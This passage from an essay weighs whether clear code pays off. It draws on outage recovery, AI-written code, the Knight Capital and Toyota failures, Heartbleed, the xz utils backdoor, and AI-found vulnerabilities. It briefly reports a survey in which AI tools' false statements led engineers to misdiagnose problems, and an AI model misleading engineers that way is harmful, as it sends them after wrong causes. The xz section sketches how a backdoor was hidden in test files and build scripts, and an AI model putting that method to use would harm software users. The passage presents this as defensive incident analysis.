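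Recovery time depends on much besides how well engineers understand the system. ACM Queue emphasizes how smoothly the many people involved work together. In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire studied this coordination across 62 incident responses at four organizations. To isolate the effect of understanding, researchers would have to compare similar outages handled by people who knew the system well and people who didn't. The STELLA workshop and Allspaw's thesis cover four outages between them, too few for that comparison. They support the claim that diagnosis depends on mental models, but they don't measure how many minutes a better model saves.

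A company can still estimate what the saving would have to be:

yearly saving = outages a year × share that require reading code × hours saved in each × cost of an hour's outage

If the billing program has six outages a year, two of them require someone to read the code, and clear code saves half an hour each time, it would prevent one hour of downtime a year. If that hour costs as much as five days of a developer's time, the yearly saving, s, doubles from 5 to 10 days. At a 30% yearly chance of scrapping the program, the savings would then be worth 17.5 days, still slightly less than the 20-day clean-up. For a service that loses the equivalent of a developer's yearly pay in an hour of downtime, the saving from shorter outages would outweigh every other saving.

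### What happens when AI writes the code

Responders have traditionally saved time by asking whoever wrote the faulty code. In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache points out that the records still list an author, but that this person may have prompted an AI assistant and never learned how the code works. Osmani calls the result comprehension debt, the gap between the code a system contains and the code that anyone understands. A team may discover this debt only during an outage, whereas technical debt usually gives some warning by slowing work down.

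The best evidence that AI assistance reduces understanding is a randomized trial that Anthropic published in 2026. Osmani reports that 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI assistance and some without. Both groups took about the same time, but on a quiz afterwards the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though people often describe it as "17% lower". It was widest on debugging, the skill that matters most in an outage.

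How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who had it write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%, almost as high as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The trial also tested newcomers to a library soon after a short task, not engineers diagnosing a system they had worked on for years.

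Two studies of longer periods point in a similar direction. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues with 32 undergraduates, in which those who relied more on AI learned less. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, examined competitive programmers' practice records and found that those with signs of AI help improved more slowly, except for a select group linked to the teams of two major contests. Both results are correlations, and weaker programmers may rely on AI more.

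*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey from July and August 2026 in which 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies said they had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey. The leaders also said that 35% of AI-generated code went live before their teams fully understood it, and 93% said that an AI's false statement had led someone to misdiagnose a problem.

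These figures show that such incidents are widespread, but not that AI-written code fails more often than human-written code. A large company that uses AI for much of its code would have some outages linked to that code even if it were better than what people write, and the reported results don't include a comparable figure for human-written code. The 93% also doesn't show how often AI misleads engineers, since a respondent could answer yes after a single bad diagnosis. Undo benefits if companies worry about debugging.

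### When AI handles the incidents

AI can also take over incident response. Engineers at PagerDuty, which sells incident-alerting software, write that agents already sort alerts and connect signals from different systems faster than a person could read five dashboards. They expect agents to start making fixes soon, and warn that people will then lose the easy incidents that teach them how the system works. InfoQ (2026) describes the same concern using the "Leftover Principle", which says that automation takes the routine work and leaves people with the unusual cases it couldn't solve. If five engineers share 50 incidents a year and AI resolves 45 of them, each engineer goes from handling ten incidents a year to handling one, probably a hard one.

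Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week may notice a small discrepancy that someone returning after months would miss. The 2017 workshop report supports this, noting that experts may need regular contact with a system to be useful quickly when an incident begins. The rest of the argument is a prediction, and it must be weighed against the downtime that AI saves by resolving the other 45 incidents faster.

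Losing a skill doesn't always matter. In a talk published by InfoQ, a speaker observes that few programmers write assembler now that compilers translate high-level languages for the machine. People also manage processes they don't fully understand. Surfing Complexity's *Controlling a process we don’t understand* compares running online services with anesthesiology and nuclear power, where operators act under uncertainty using displays and alarms. But anesthesiologists keep in practice by treating routine patients, and engineers would lose that kind of practice if AI handled all the routine incidents. A team that delegates these incidents to AI could preserve some of the practice by having engineers diagnose a few themselves, though those outages would last slightly longer.

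## Two failures traced to poorly understood code: Knight Capital and Toyota

The savings estimated so far come from routine work and ordinary outages. They leave out disasters, which are too rare to appear in most studies but can cost more than all the routine work on a system. Failures at the trading firm Knight Capital and at Toyota show how code that people don't fully understand might contribute to a disaster, though the evidence is much stronger for Knight.

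### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software, SMARS, made trades that nobody had requested, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

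SMARS split each customer's order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers as dead code, which is code that is no longer meant to run but is still in the system. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. A simplified sketch (not Knight's actual code) shows the effect:

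```python
if order.flag == "yes":                      # use Power Peg
    while order.shares_filled < order.size:  # since 2005, nothing here updates shares_filled
        send_child_order(order)
```

Once the counter had moved, this loop could never finish. That did no harm as long as no order carried the flag.

In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, so "yes" now meant that an order belonged to the new program. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

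From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete.

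Engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. The engineers reasonably suspected the latest release, but they did not realize that the change in the flag's meaning had made the old version unsafe.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. Its own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press's *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and it later merged with a rival, Getco. The SEC (2013) imposed a $12 million penalty, its first under a rule that requires brokers to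 control the risks of their market access.

### Which measure would have prevented the loss

Several measures could each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller:

| Measure | Effect on August 1 | Other faults it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Power Peg in 2003 | The eighth server has no faulty function to run | Those involving old code |
| Retest Power Peg in 2005 | Knight could find the broken counter | Those that tests of unused code reveal |
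| Give the new code its own flag | The eighth server doesn't start Power Peg | Those caused by reused flags |
| Have a second technician check the servers | Knight could find the missed server | Other installation mistakes |
| Treat the emails as alerts | Staff have almost 90 minutes to react | Those that produce error messages |
| Stop trading automatically at a limit | Trading stops early, after a smaller loss | Most faults that send unwanted orders |

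The SEC singled out the retest, the second check and the emails as missed chances to prevent the failure. Deleting Power Peg would have been the most direct solution, but someone would have had to do it years before there was any sign of danger, and it would have protected Knight only against failures caused by old code.

An automatic limit is the best single answer, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the cause. Knight already had a suitable limit on paper. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so even a limit that took a full minute to act might have saved Knight some $450 million. (The real rates surely varied.)

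An earlier accident supports this answer. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether the firm had adequate protection against erroneous orders in general. A general check on outgoing orders might have reduced both losses, but deleting Power Peg would not have prevented the one in 2011.

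Only two of the six measures, deleting dead code and giving the new code its own flag, would have made the program itself easier to understand. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls and didn't assess whether the rest of SMARS was readable. The Knight case is therefore good evidence for removing dead code, but not for tidying code in general.

Knight's monitoring tools were also hard to interpret. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so they had to know them already. The account also mixed positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Clearer monitoring might have shortened the 45-minute failure even with the same code.

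### What NASA found in Toyota's cars

With the 2002 Camry, Toyota began replacing the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine's throttle with sensors, a motor and software. The throttle controls the engine's power by regulating how much air reaches it. Some drivers reported that their cars had accelerated when they weren't pressing the pedal. At Congress's request, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated with help from NASA engineers.

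NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) found no proof that the electronics had caused the large accelerations drivers described, and judged the electronics an unlikely cause. The engineers found that, in theory, two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a pressed pedal, or a software malfunction could open the throttle without the monitoring system detecting it. They searched more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to such a malfunction and found none. Complaints had risen with publicity rather than with the introduction of the electronic throttle.

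NASA warned that the lack of proof of an electronic cause "does not mean it could not occur". Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful, and said there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas", according to Automotive Fleet. The U.S. Department of Transportation said the only causes NHTSA and NASA had identified were pedals that stuck and pedals that became trapped.

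The engineers also described how hard the code was to check. They counted 11,528 global variables, excluding constants. Any part of a program can read or change a global variable, so if the throttle setting were stored in one and had a wrong value, an engineer might have to search the whole program to find what changed it. Nine files of code for learning the pedal's resting position referred to 1,255 global variables defined elsewhere. NASA estimated that it would take 17 to 34 weeks to check by hand whether the program's tasks could interfere with each other through such variables. Toyota said it had done this check, and NASA found no errors in a small random sample.

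One object also had 1,002 names, and some names referred to different objects in different files. The longest function had 740 lines, and some files were near-copies of others. NASA concluded that such practices could make problems hard to diagnose and the software harder to analyze.

But the code looked better by other measures. It had plenty of comments and a strict system of prefixes for variable names. Coverity, a tool that looks for likely mistakes, reported 0.74 warnings per thousand lines, or 1.41 when comments and blank lines were not counted. NASA wrote that a figure near or below one generally indicates a well-managed development process.

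### The testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry in Oklahoma in September 2007 when it crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota. At the October 2013 trial, two software experts testified for them: Michael Barr, an engineer whose team had studied Toyota's code for about 18 months, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical systems.

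In *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr called the program "spaghetti code", code whose paths are hard to follow. Sixty-seven functions had a cyclomatic complexity above 50, which Barr considered untestable, and the function that calculated the throttle angle scored over 100, compared with 4 for the late-fee functions. Barr also testified that NASA had relied on wrong information, because Toyota had told it that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, which it couldn't, and had understated how full an important area of memory might get.

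Barr's explanation of the crash centered on one of the program's 24 tasks, which the court called Task X. It would work like this:

1. A hardware fault or a software bug corrupts the part of memory that records which tasks should run, and Task X stops.
2. Task X normally turns the position of the accelerator pedal into a throttle setting. With Task X dead, the pedal has no effect, but another task goes on applying the last setting in memory.
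3. The program's five fail-safe modes stop as well, because they are also part of Task X.
4. The "watchdog", which should restart the computer when its software stops working, doesn't notice, because other tasks are still running.
5. A separate monitoring chip reacts only when the driver presses or releases the brake. A driver who was already braking might have to take their foot completely off the brake before the chip cut the power.

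Engineers tested what happened when tasks stopped running. For 15 of the 24 tasks, the car's safeguards failed to detect the stoppage in at least one test. In a test with cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, a car passed 90 and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

Koopman concentrated on the safety design. In extracts published by Benjaminson (2014), Koopman testified that random faults are unavoidable and that Toyota's design had a single point of failure, a place where one fault could defeat the whole system. Safety Research and Strategies (2013) quotes Koopman's testimony on global variables: "five, ten, okay, fine. 10,000, no, we're done."

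The jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $1.5 million for each victim (Barr, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Center for Auto Safety, 2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

### What the trial left unproved

Nobody showed that Task X had died in Bookout's car. Barr acknowledged that the specific defect could not be identified with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased any trace. The argument worked by elimination. Experts had found no mechanical fault, and photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal. The car had also left 150 feet of skid marks, which Koopman (2014) took to mean that the throttle was open while the driver braked. The tests showed what would happen if a task died, but they did not measure how often tasks die in customers' cars.

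Toyota had long denied that its electronics were at fault. According to Auto123, the company said in 2010 that extensive testing had found no sign of a malfunction that could cause unintended acceleration. Ishii, a Toyota engineer, testified before the trial that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important.

The strongest critic of the testimony is David Cummings, a software engineer whose company has since worked for several carmakers. Cummings points out that a driver with a foot on the brake has normally taken it off the accelerator. If Task X was still running at that moment, it would already have closed the throttle, and the throttle would stay closed if the task later stopped. The theory therefore also needs something to open the throttle, such as the memory fault changing the stored throttle setting. Barr's slides allow for this, since a single corruption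 could kill the task and open the throttle, but the explanation then depends on a more specific fault.

In *why every embedded software developer* (2017), Cummings also disputes the criticisms based on global variables and rule violations, and the plaintiffs' estimate that unintended acceleration should occur somewhere among Toyota's cars every week or two. The number of rule violations is indeed a poor measure of how dangerous the program was, as with the violations that SonarQube counts. Barr found more than 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for the car industry. NASA checked 35 of the rules and found about 7,100 violations, but three-quarters of these broke just two rules about macros, a kind of shorthand in the code.

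Other safety engineers sided with the plaintiffs' experts. In the mailing-list discussion *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017), Matthew Squair objected that Cummings was asking for proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not. Squair added that Toyota could have challenged the testimony in detail and hadn't. In the same discussion, Ladkin, another safety researcher, called Cummings's arguments poor. But a verdict on what probably happened in one crash doesn't establish what caused other drivers' complaints.

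Even if Barr was right about the crash, illegible code was only part of the problem. Better names and shorter functions would not stop a hardware fault from changing a bit in memory. The failure he proposed depends mainly on design, because the fail-safes were in the same task as the function they were supposed to protect. Clearer code might have helped reviewers notice this, but so might a diagram of the design. Barr also told the court that Toyota had never reviewed the monitoring chip's software, which a supplier had written, and didn't have a copy of its source code. If so, making that code clearer would not have helped Toyota's engineers find mistakes in it.

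The code's illegibility more clearly raised the cost of finding out what had happened. After months of work by NASA and a year and a half by Barr's team, engineers still disagreed about whether the software was to blame. A company that can't show its software is safe may have to pay for lawyers, experts and settlements even if the software caused no harm. Simpler code would have made the investigation easier, but it could not have recovered the evidence that a restart erased.

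### Hindsight and the systems that didn't fail

People who investigate a failure already know how it ended, so the warnings look clearer to them than they were at the time. The 97 emails at Knight that morning were automated messages of a kind that staff didn't normally read, though they seem impossible to miss now. Nobody has published how many similar messages had turned out to be harmless.

The same applies to the dead code. If deleting Power Peg would have taken two days, those two days would have saved $460 million. But nobody in 2003 could have known that this was the function to delete. If Knight had 500 pieces of unused code, removing them all at the same rate would have taken 1,000 days, and 499 of the deletions would have prevented nothing. The fair comparison is between the $460 million multiplied by its probability and the cost of the whole clean-up. (The two days and the 500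 pieces are invented for illustration.)

Investigators also tend to find the kind of cause they are looking for. The SEC was enforcing a rule about risk controls and found that controls were missing, while the plaintiffs in Oklahoma hired software experts, who found flaws in the software. Both sets of findings may be accurate, but neither investigation set out to measure how much each weakness contributed. At Knight, the loss required a faulty function, a reused flag, a missed server, unread emails and a missing limit all at once, so calling any one of them "the cause" is partly a choice.

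A further problem is that people write postmortems about systems that fail and rarely about similar systems that don't. Suppose an industry has 1,000 systems, of which 900 are tangled and 100 are clear:

| | Systems | Disasters in ten years | Share that had a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Clear | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Tangled code makes no difference in this example. It appears in nine of the ten postmortems because tangled systems are more common, but someone who read all ten might conclude that it causes disasters. If the 100 clear systems had suffered no disasters, the same nine postmortems would be weak evidence that clarity helps. No one could distinguish the two situations from the postmortems alone.

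Nobody knows how often poorly understood code causes failures in cars and trading systems. In *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019), David Rosenthal doubts that Toyota was an outlier. If other carmakers' code was just as tangled but their cars had fewer accidents of this kind, Toyota's tangled code explains less than it seems to. Their cars may also have had just as many accidents that nobody counted. In the mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones doubted that measurements of code could even distinguish a well-tested system from a poorly tested one.

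The Knight and Toyota cases can therefore illustrate how a failure may happen, and Knight shows how large the loss can be. But we can't infer from them how often such failures occur, or how much less often they would occur with clearer code.

### Rare losses in the lifetime calculation

A rare loss still belongs in the yearly saving, s. The amount to add is

extra yearly saving = chance of the loss each year × share of that chance removed × size of the loss

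Suppose a trading firm could lose $460 million through a fault in its order router, and that a clean-up would halve the chance of this happening. If a developer's day costs $1,000, the saving can be converted into days of work. With a 10% discount rate and a 10% yearly chance of scrapping the system, the break-even formula values each day saved per year at 4.5 days of work now:

| Chance of the loss each year | Extra saving (days a year) | Clean-up it would justify (days) |
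|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 10,350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 230 | 1,035 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 | 104 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 10 |

If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, preventing it would justify more than 1,000 days of work, enough to delete all 500 pieces of unused code in the earlier example. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it would justify only ten days. A firm can't tell from two failures which row applies to it, and the share of the risk that a clean-up removes is just as uncertain. If the clean-up removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, every figure in the last two columns would fall by four-fifths.

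For most software the possible loss is much smaller. If the worst plausible error in the billing program would cost $200,000 in refunds and lost customers, and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, halving that chance saves $1,000 a year, or one day of work. The yearly saving, s, then rises from 5 days to 6, so most of it still comes from routine work.

Other safeguards can also reduce the value of clear code. Suppose the trading firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disastrous fault, and it installs an automatic limit that cuts the loss from $460 million to $10 million. The limit saves $450,000 a year on average, or 450 days of work. With the limit in place, halving the chance of the fault saves only $5,000 a year, or 5 days of work, compared with 230 days without the limit. A firm with no such limit should probably install one before starting a large clean-up of its code,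 and then check that the limit stops trading.

Expected loss understates the danger when a single failure could destroy the company. Knight's losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A firm facing that risk may reasonably spend more than the expected loss on prevention, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they would get back in claims on average. Expected loss also omits harm to people outside the company unless someone adds it. Faulty throttle software in a car can kill people, so an estimate based only on what the carmaker might pay in court would be too low.

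A firm can't easily correct a wrong estimate of this risk from experience. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, a firm that skips the clean-up has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without it. Its managers would see the money they had saved but no sign of the risk.

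## Vulnerabilities hidden in hard-to-read code

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to steal data or take over a computer. Hard-to-read code could make vulnerabilities more common, because reviewers may overlook honest mistakes in it and dishonest programmers may hide deliberate flaws there. If so, the yearly saving, s, should include the cost of the break-ins that clear code prevents. The best-known accidental vulnerability is Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the best-known deliberate one is the backdoor in xz utils, a set of compression tools.

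### Heartbleed's missing check

Many websites use OpenSSL to encrypt their connections with visitors. One of its features, the heartbeat, lets a computer check that the other end of a connection still works. The computer sends a short message, states how long it is and asks for a copy back. This sketch (simplified, and not OpenSSL's actual code) shows how a server answered:

```python
def answer_heartbeat(memory, start, stated_length):
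    return memory[start : start + stated_length]
```

If the message is "bird" and the stated length is 4, the server returns "bird". If the stated length is 60,000, it returns "bird" followed by the next 59,996 characters in its memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption key. According to OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014), an attacker could read up to 64 kilobytes this way. A few extra lines of code fixed the flaw by adding the missing check of the stated length against the real one.

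Robin Seggelmann, an academic who specialized in internet protocols, wrote the faulty code. Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet* recounts that Stephen Henson, an OpenSSL developer, reviewed it at about 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve 2011. Henson missed the mistake, and the code went into a release in March 2012.

The flaw went unnoticed for two years. Wheeler (2014) reports in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that Neel Mehta of Google found it on March 21, 2014, while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on April 2 with a testing tool that flagged the server's unusually long replies. By one estimate, the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites.

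### OpenSSL before Heartbleed, and LibreSSL

When Heartbleed became public, OpenSSL had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, no style guide and no rule requiring review of new code, according to Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*. Walden also says the project had no full-time developers, though Wheeler counts one.

OpenSSL received $2,000 a year in donations, which people often mistake for its entire income. Its foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, as Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's money, explained in a post reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014). Even so, the foundation never took in more than $1 million in a year.

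The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, responded by starting their own version of the library, called LibreSSL. According to OpenBSD's slides, the original had 388,000 lines of C, and the team deleted about 90,000 lines in the first 30 days. In Ars Technica, OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, listed leftovers they had found, including thousands of lines for the old operating system VMS, thousands more for early versions of Windows, and support for FIPS, a set of US government encryption standards. Other programs could still use the library as before. But Wheeler notes that US government users need FIPS support, so some of the simplification made LibreSSL less suitable for them.

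*LibreSSL at BSDCan*, notes on a talk by the LibreSSL developer Bob Beck, identifies OpenSSL's memory system as the final straw. OpenSSL kept memory it had finished using instead of returning it to the operating system, which prevented safety tools from detecting some mistakes. The system was also hard to understand. Kupsch and Miller, two researchers who studied Heartbleed, described the system incorrectly in a paper, which they corrected after Wheeler and another engineer had each worked through the code.

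### Unreadable or only unread?

Mehta found the heartbeat flaw by reading the code, so the code was not too hard for a person to read. The flaw was easy to miss because it was a missing line. To notice it, a reader had to ask whether the sender might lie about the length. A name such as `length_claimed_by_sender` might have prompted that question, but shorter functions would not have. Wheeler thinks reviewers would probably have caught the flaw if a checklist had required them to confirm that the program validates every incoming value. A test that sent a wrong length would have found it immediately.

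Complexity was a bigger obstacle for the automatic tools. Synopsys' *detecting heartbleed with static analysis* explains that Coverity, the tool NASA ran on Toyota's code, missed the flaw because it could not recognize that the data came from outside the program. Wheeler says most such tools failed because OpenSSL's code was complicated, although a lesser-known one, CQual++, did find the flaw.

Bad code may also have kept readers away. An OpenBSD slide reads, "Horrible code actively discourages outside involvement," and Beck said nobody had looked because the code was too horrible. But Beck's LibreSSL team was promoting a rival to OpenSSL. Marquess instead told CACM that publishing code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

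The timing of the recovery supports Marquess. Walden estimates that monthly commits rose from about 46 to about 169 right after Heartbleed, when publicity and money arrived, but the main clean-up of the code began ten months later. From 2014 to 2016 people reported 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, or about 30 a year, compared with 4 a year before. All but five were in code written before Heartbleed. OpenSSL's code had therefore gone mostly unread, and its poor quality was probably one of several reasons.

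We can't tell from Walden's figures whether the clean-up itself made OpenSSL safer. Average cyclomatic complexity fell by about 7%. People reported about as many vulnerabilities a year from 2017 to 2019 as in the four years before Heartbleed, but their average severity fell from 5.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale. In the same period, the project also gained paid developers, compulsory reviews and regular fuzz testing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs. Only 16 vulnerability records include the method of discovery, which was fuzz testing in every case.

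An earlier accident is better evidence that unreadable code can cause a vulnerability. In 2006 a developer at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, changed OpenSSL to remove a warning from a testing tool. The change broke the random number generator used to make encryption keys. The developer didn't fully understand the code and had asked for help. Other people looked at it, but Wheeler writes that its complexity made it hard for them to see the danger.

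### The xz backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The one in xz utils began with a long effort to win trust. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful changes. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked volunteer maintainer to accept help, and Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases. The attack then worked like this:

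1. Jia Tan added two compressed files to the project's public repository, apparently as test data. The names, which Patrakov (2024) lists, presented one as a deliberately corrupt file. Compression software needs such files to test how it handles errors.
2. The files contained most of the malicious code in disguised form.
3. The release archives, which Linux distributors download to build the software, contained an extra piece of build script that was not in the repository.
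4. When a distributor built the software, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the compression library. On some systems the program that handles remote logins, ssh, loads this library.

Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that someone who read only the repository would have found nothing wrong. People can't read compressed data, and few check whether a release archive matches the repository. The attack could have stayed hidden even if the library's ordinary source code had been perfectly clear.

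Andres Freund, a database developer, not a security analyst, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first infected release. He noticed that ssh logins on a test version of Debian took about half a second longer than usual and used a lot of processing power. He describes tracing the problem to the compression library in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). At first he suspected someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the original was infected too.

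The attack succeeded for those weeks because people relied on a contributor's reputation instead of checking the work. Jia Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the resulting errors on public mailing lists. In a reply to Freund, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of Linux kernel changes involving Jia Tan.

A kind of legibility that Code Health does not measure could have helped. Hiding code in the test files would have been harder if a readable program had generated them. If distributors had built the software directly from the repository, the extra script would not have run. Both practices make it easier to check where a program came from, which matters as much as being able to follow its functions.

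### Complexity as a predictor of vulnerabilities

*Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested the link between complicated code and vulnerabilities in two large programs, the Firefox browser and a version of the Linux kernel. It used 28 measures covering each file's complexity, how often it had changed and who had worked on it. At least 24 of them differed in the expected direction between vulnerable files and the rest.

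They then tried to predict which files were vulnerable. For Firefox, the results varied by release:

| | Models using complexity only | Models using the history of changes and developers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable files found | 76–86% | 68–88% |
| Other files wrongly flagged | 22–34% | 17–26% |
| Share of all code in the flagged files | 74–85% | 49–65% |

The complexity models found most of the vulnerable files largely by flagging the long ones. An inspector would have had to read at least about three-quarters of the code, at best 7% less than if the files had been picked at random. On the Linux kernel, no complexity model met the researchers' target of finding 70% of vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the others, though the models that used history usually did.

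Even the better models produced mostly false alarms, because vulnerable files are rare. If 110 of 11,000 files are vulnerable, a model that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 24% of the others will flag 88 vulnerable files and about 2,600 safe ones. Only 3% of its warnings will be correct. Shin and colleagues calculate that inspecting the flagged files of one Firefox release, at one file a day, would take an engineer more than seven years.

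An earlier study by Shin and Williams of Firefox's JavaScript engine found a correlation of at most 0.30 between a function's complexity and its vulnerabilities. The study's model raised few false alarms but missed more than 79% of the vulnerable functions.

These studies count only known vulnerabilities, and that number depends on how hard people have looked. By that count, OpenSSL would have seemed safer in 2013 than in 2016. If researchers inspect complicated files more closely, they will find more flaws there even if simple files have just as many. File length is also a confounder, as it was for defects. Wheeler suspected that simplifying code makes it more secure but had seen no rigorous data to confirm this. The association between complexity and vulnerabilities is real but weak, and it doesn't show how many break-ins a clean-up would prevent.

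### Whether clear code helps attackers

Code that is easy to read helps attackers as well as defenders. The standard reply to this objection is that security should not depend on secrecy. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle: a system should remain safe even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The principle is sound advice for designers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Real programs contain flaws that nobody has found yet, and it matters who finds them first. If tangled code delays attackers by a year and defenders by a month, it protects the system for a while.

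Tangled code is unlikely to give defenders that advantage for long. They have to understand the code every time they change it, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. Attackers may also not need the source code. Codenomicon found Heartbleed by examining a server's replies, and AI can now reconstruct how a program works from its compiled form. A company that wants secrecy can write clear code and keep the source private.

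### Old flaws that AI found

AI has made it much cheaper to read code in search of vulnerabilities. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12, all found by an AI system from the security company AISLE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* dates some of them to 1998. Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* puts the total at 20, including three earlier finds and five more in April.

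AISLE sells this service, but the OpenSSL developers' records support its account. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits two AISLE researchers and one outsider with finding a moderate-severity flaw in which the library failed to validate values in a file. This is the same general kind of mistake as Heartbleed, in much newer code. But OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* rates one of the April flaws as low severity because it affects only an uncommon set-up.

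OpenBSD, whose developers had criticized OpenSSL's code so harshly, had a flaw of its own dating from 1998. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how an Anthropic model found the flaw, which let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the internet. The faulty code kept a list of gaps in the data that another computer had received, and checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start so extreme that the arithmetic overflowed, and the program treated it as both below one limit and above another. The program then deleted the only item in its list, tried to attach a new item to it, and crashed.

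A careful human reader could easily dismiss this case, because no ordinary number can be both below the lower limit and above the higher one. Clearer names would have done little to reveal the problem. The model could identify a possible bug in the code and then run the program to test for it. Carlini and colleagues ran the search a thousand times for under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The 20-day clean-up in the billing example would cost $20,000 at $1,000 per developer-day, but the search figure excludes the work of checking and fixing what the model found. A team whose main concern is security should probably pay for such a search before a general clean-up.

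We can't tell from AI's discoveries how much human review had achieved, because AI could find only the flaws that reviewers had left behind. Five remaining flaws could mean that reviewers had caught 95 out of 100, or only five out of ten. The discoveries do show that decades of public scrutiny had not made these programs free of vulnerabilities, which is a reason to keep the security-critical part of a system small or to prove it correct by machine.

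Whether human legibility now matters less depends on the task. It probably matters less for finding flaws, since an AI system doesn't get bored or put off by tangled code, but nobody has yet compared how well AI finds vulnerabilities in clear and tangled versions of the same program.

Repairs still depend partly on people. When Carlini and colleagues published their account in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because reports were checked by hand before being sent. AI can also write repairs, and Fort reports that half of AISLE's findings shipped with AISLE's own fixes. But someone has to judge whether a repair is safe, because even well-meant changes can create vulnerabilities. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the same Anthropic model found a bug from 2003 that was harmless until developers refactored the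 code in 2010 and made it a vulnerability.

Attackers can run the same kind of search, so the time between finding a flaw and repairing it now matters more. If maintainers need a month to understand and fix a flaw in tangled code but only a week in clear code, each flaw leaves the tangled system exposed for about three weeks longer.

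## Keeping the security-critical part small enough to check

Fixing flaws one by one, however quickly, never shows that none are left. A team can instead arrange a system so that its security depends on a small part, a few thousand lines long, and then check that part thoroughly. For security, only that part's code needs to be very clear.

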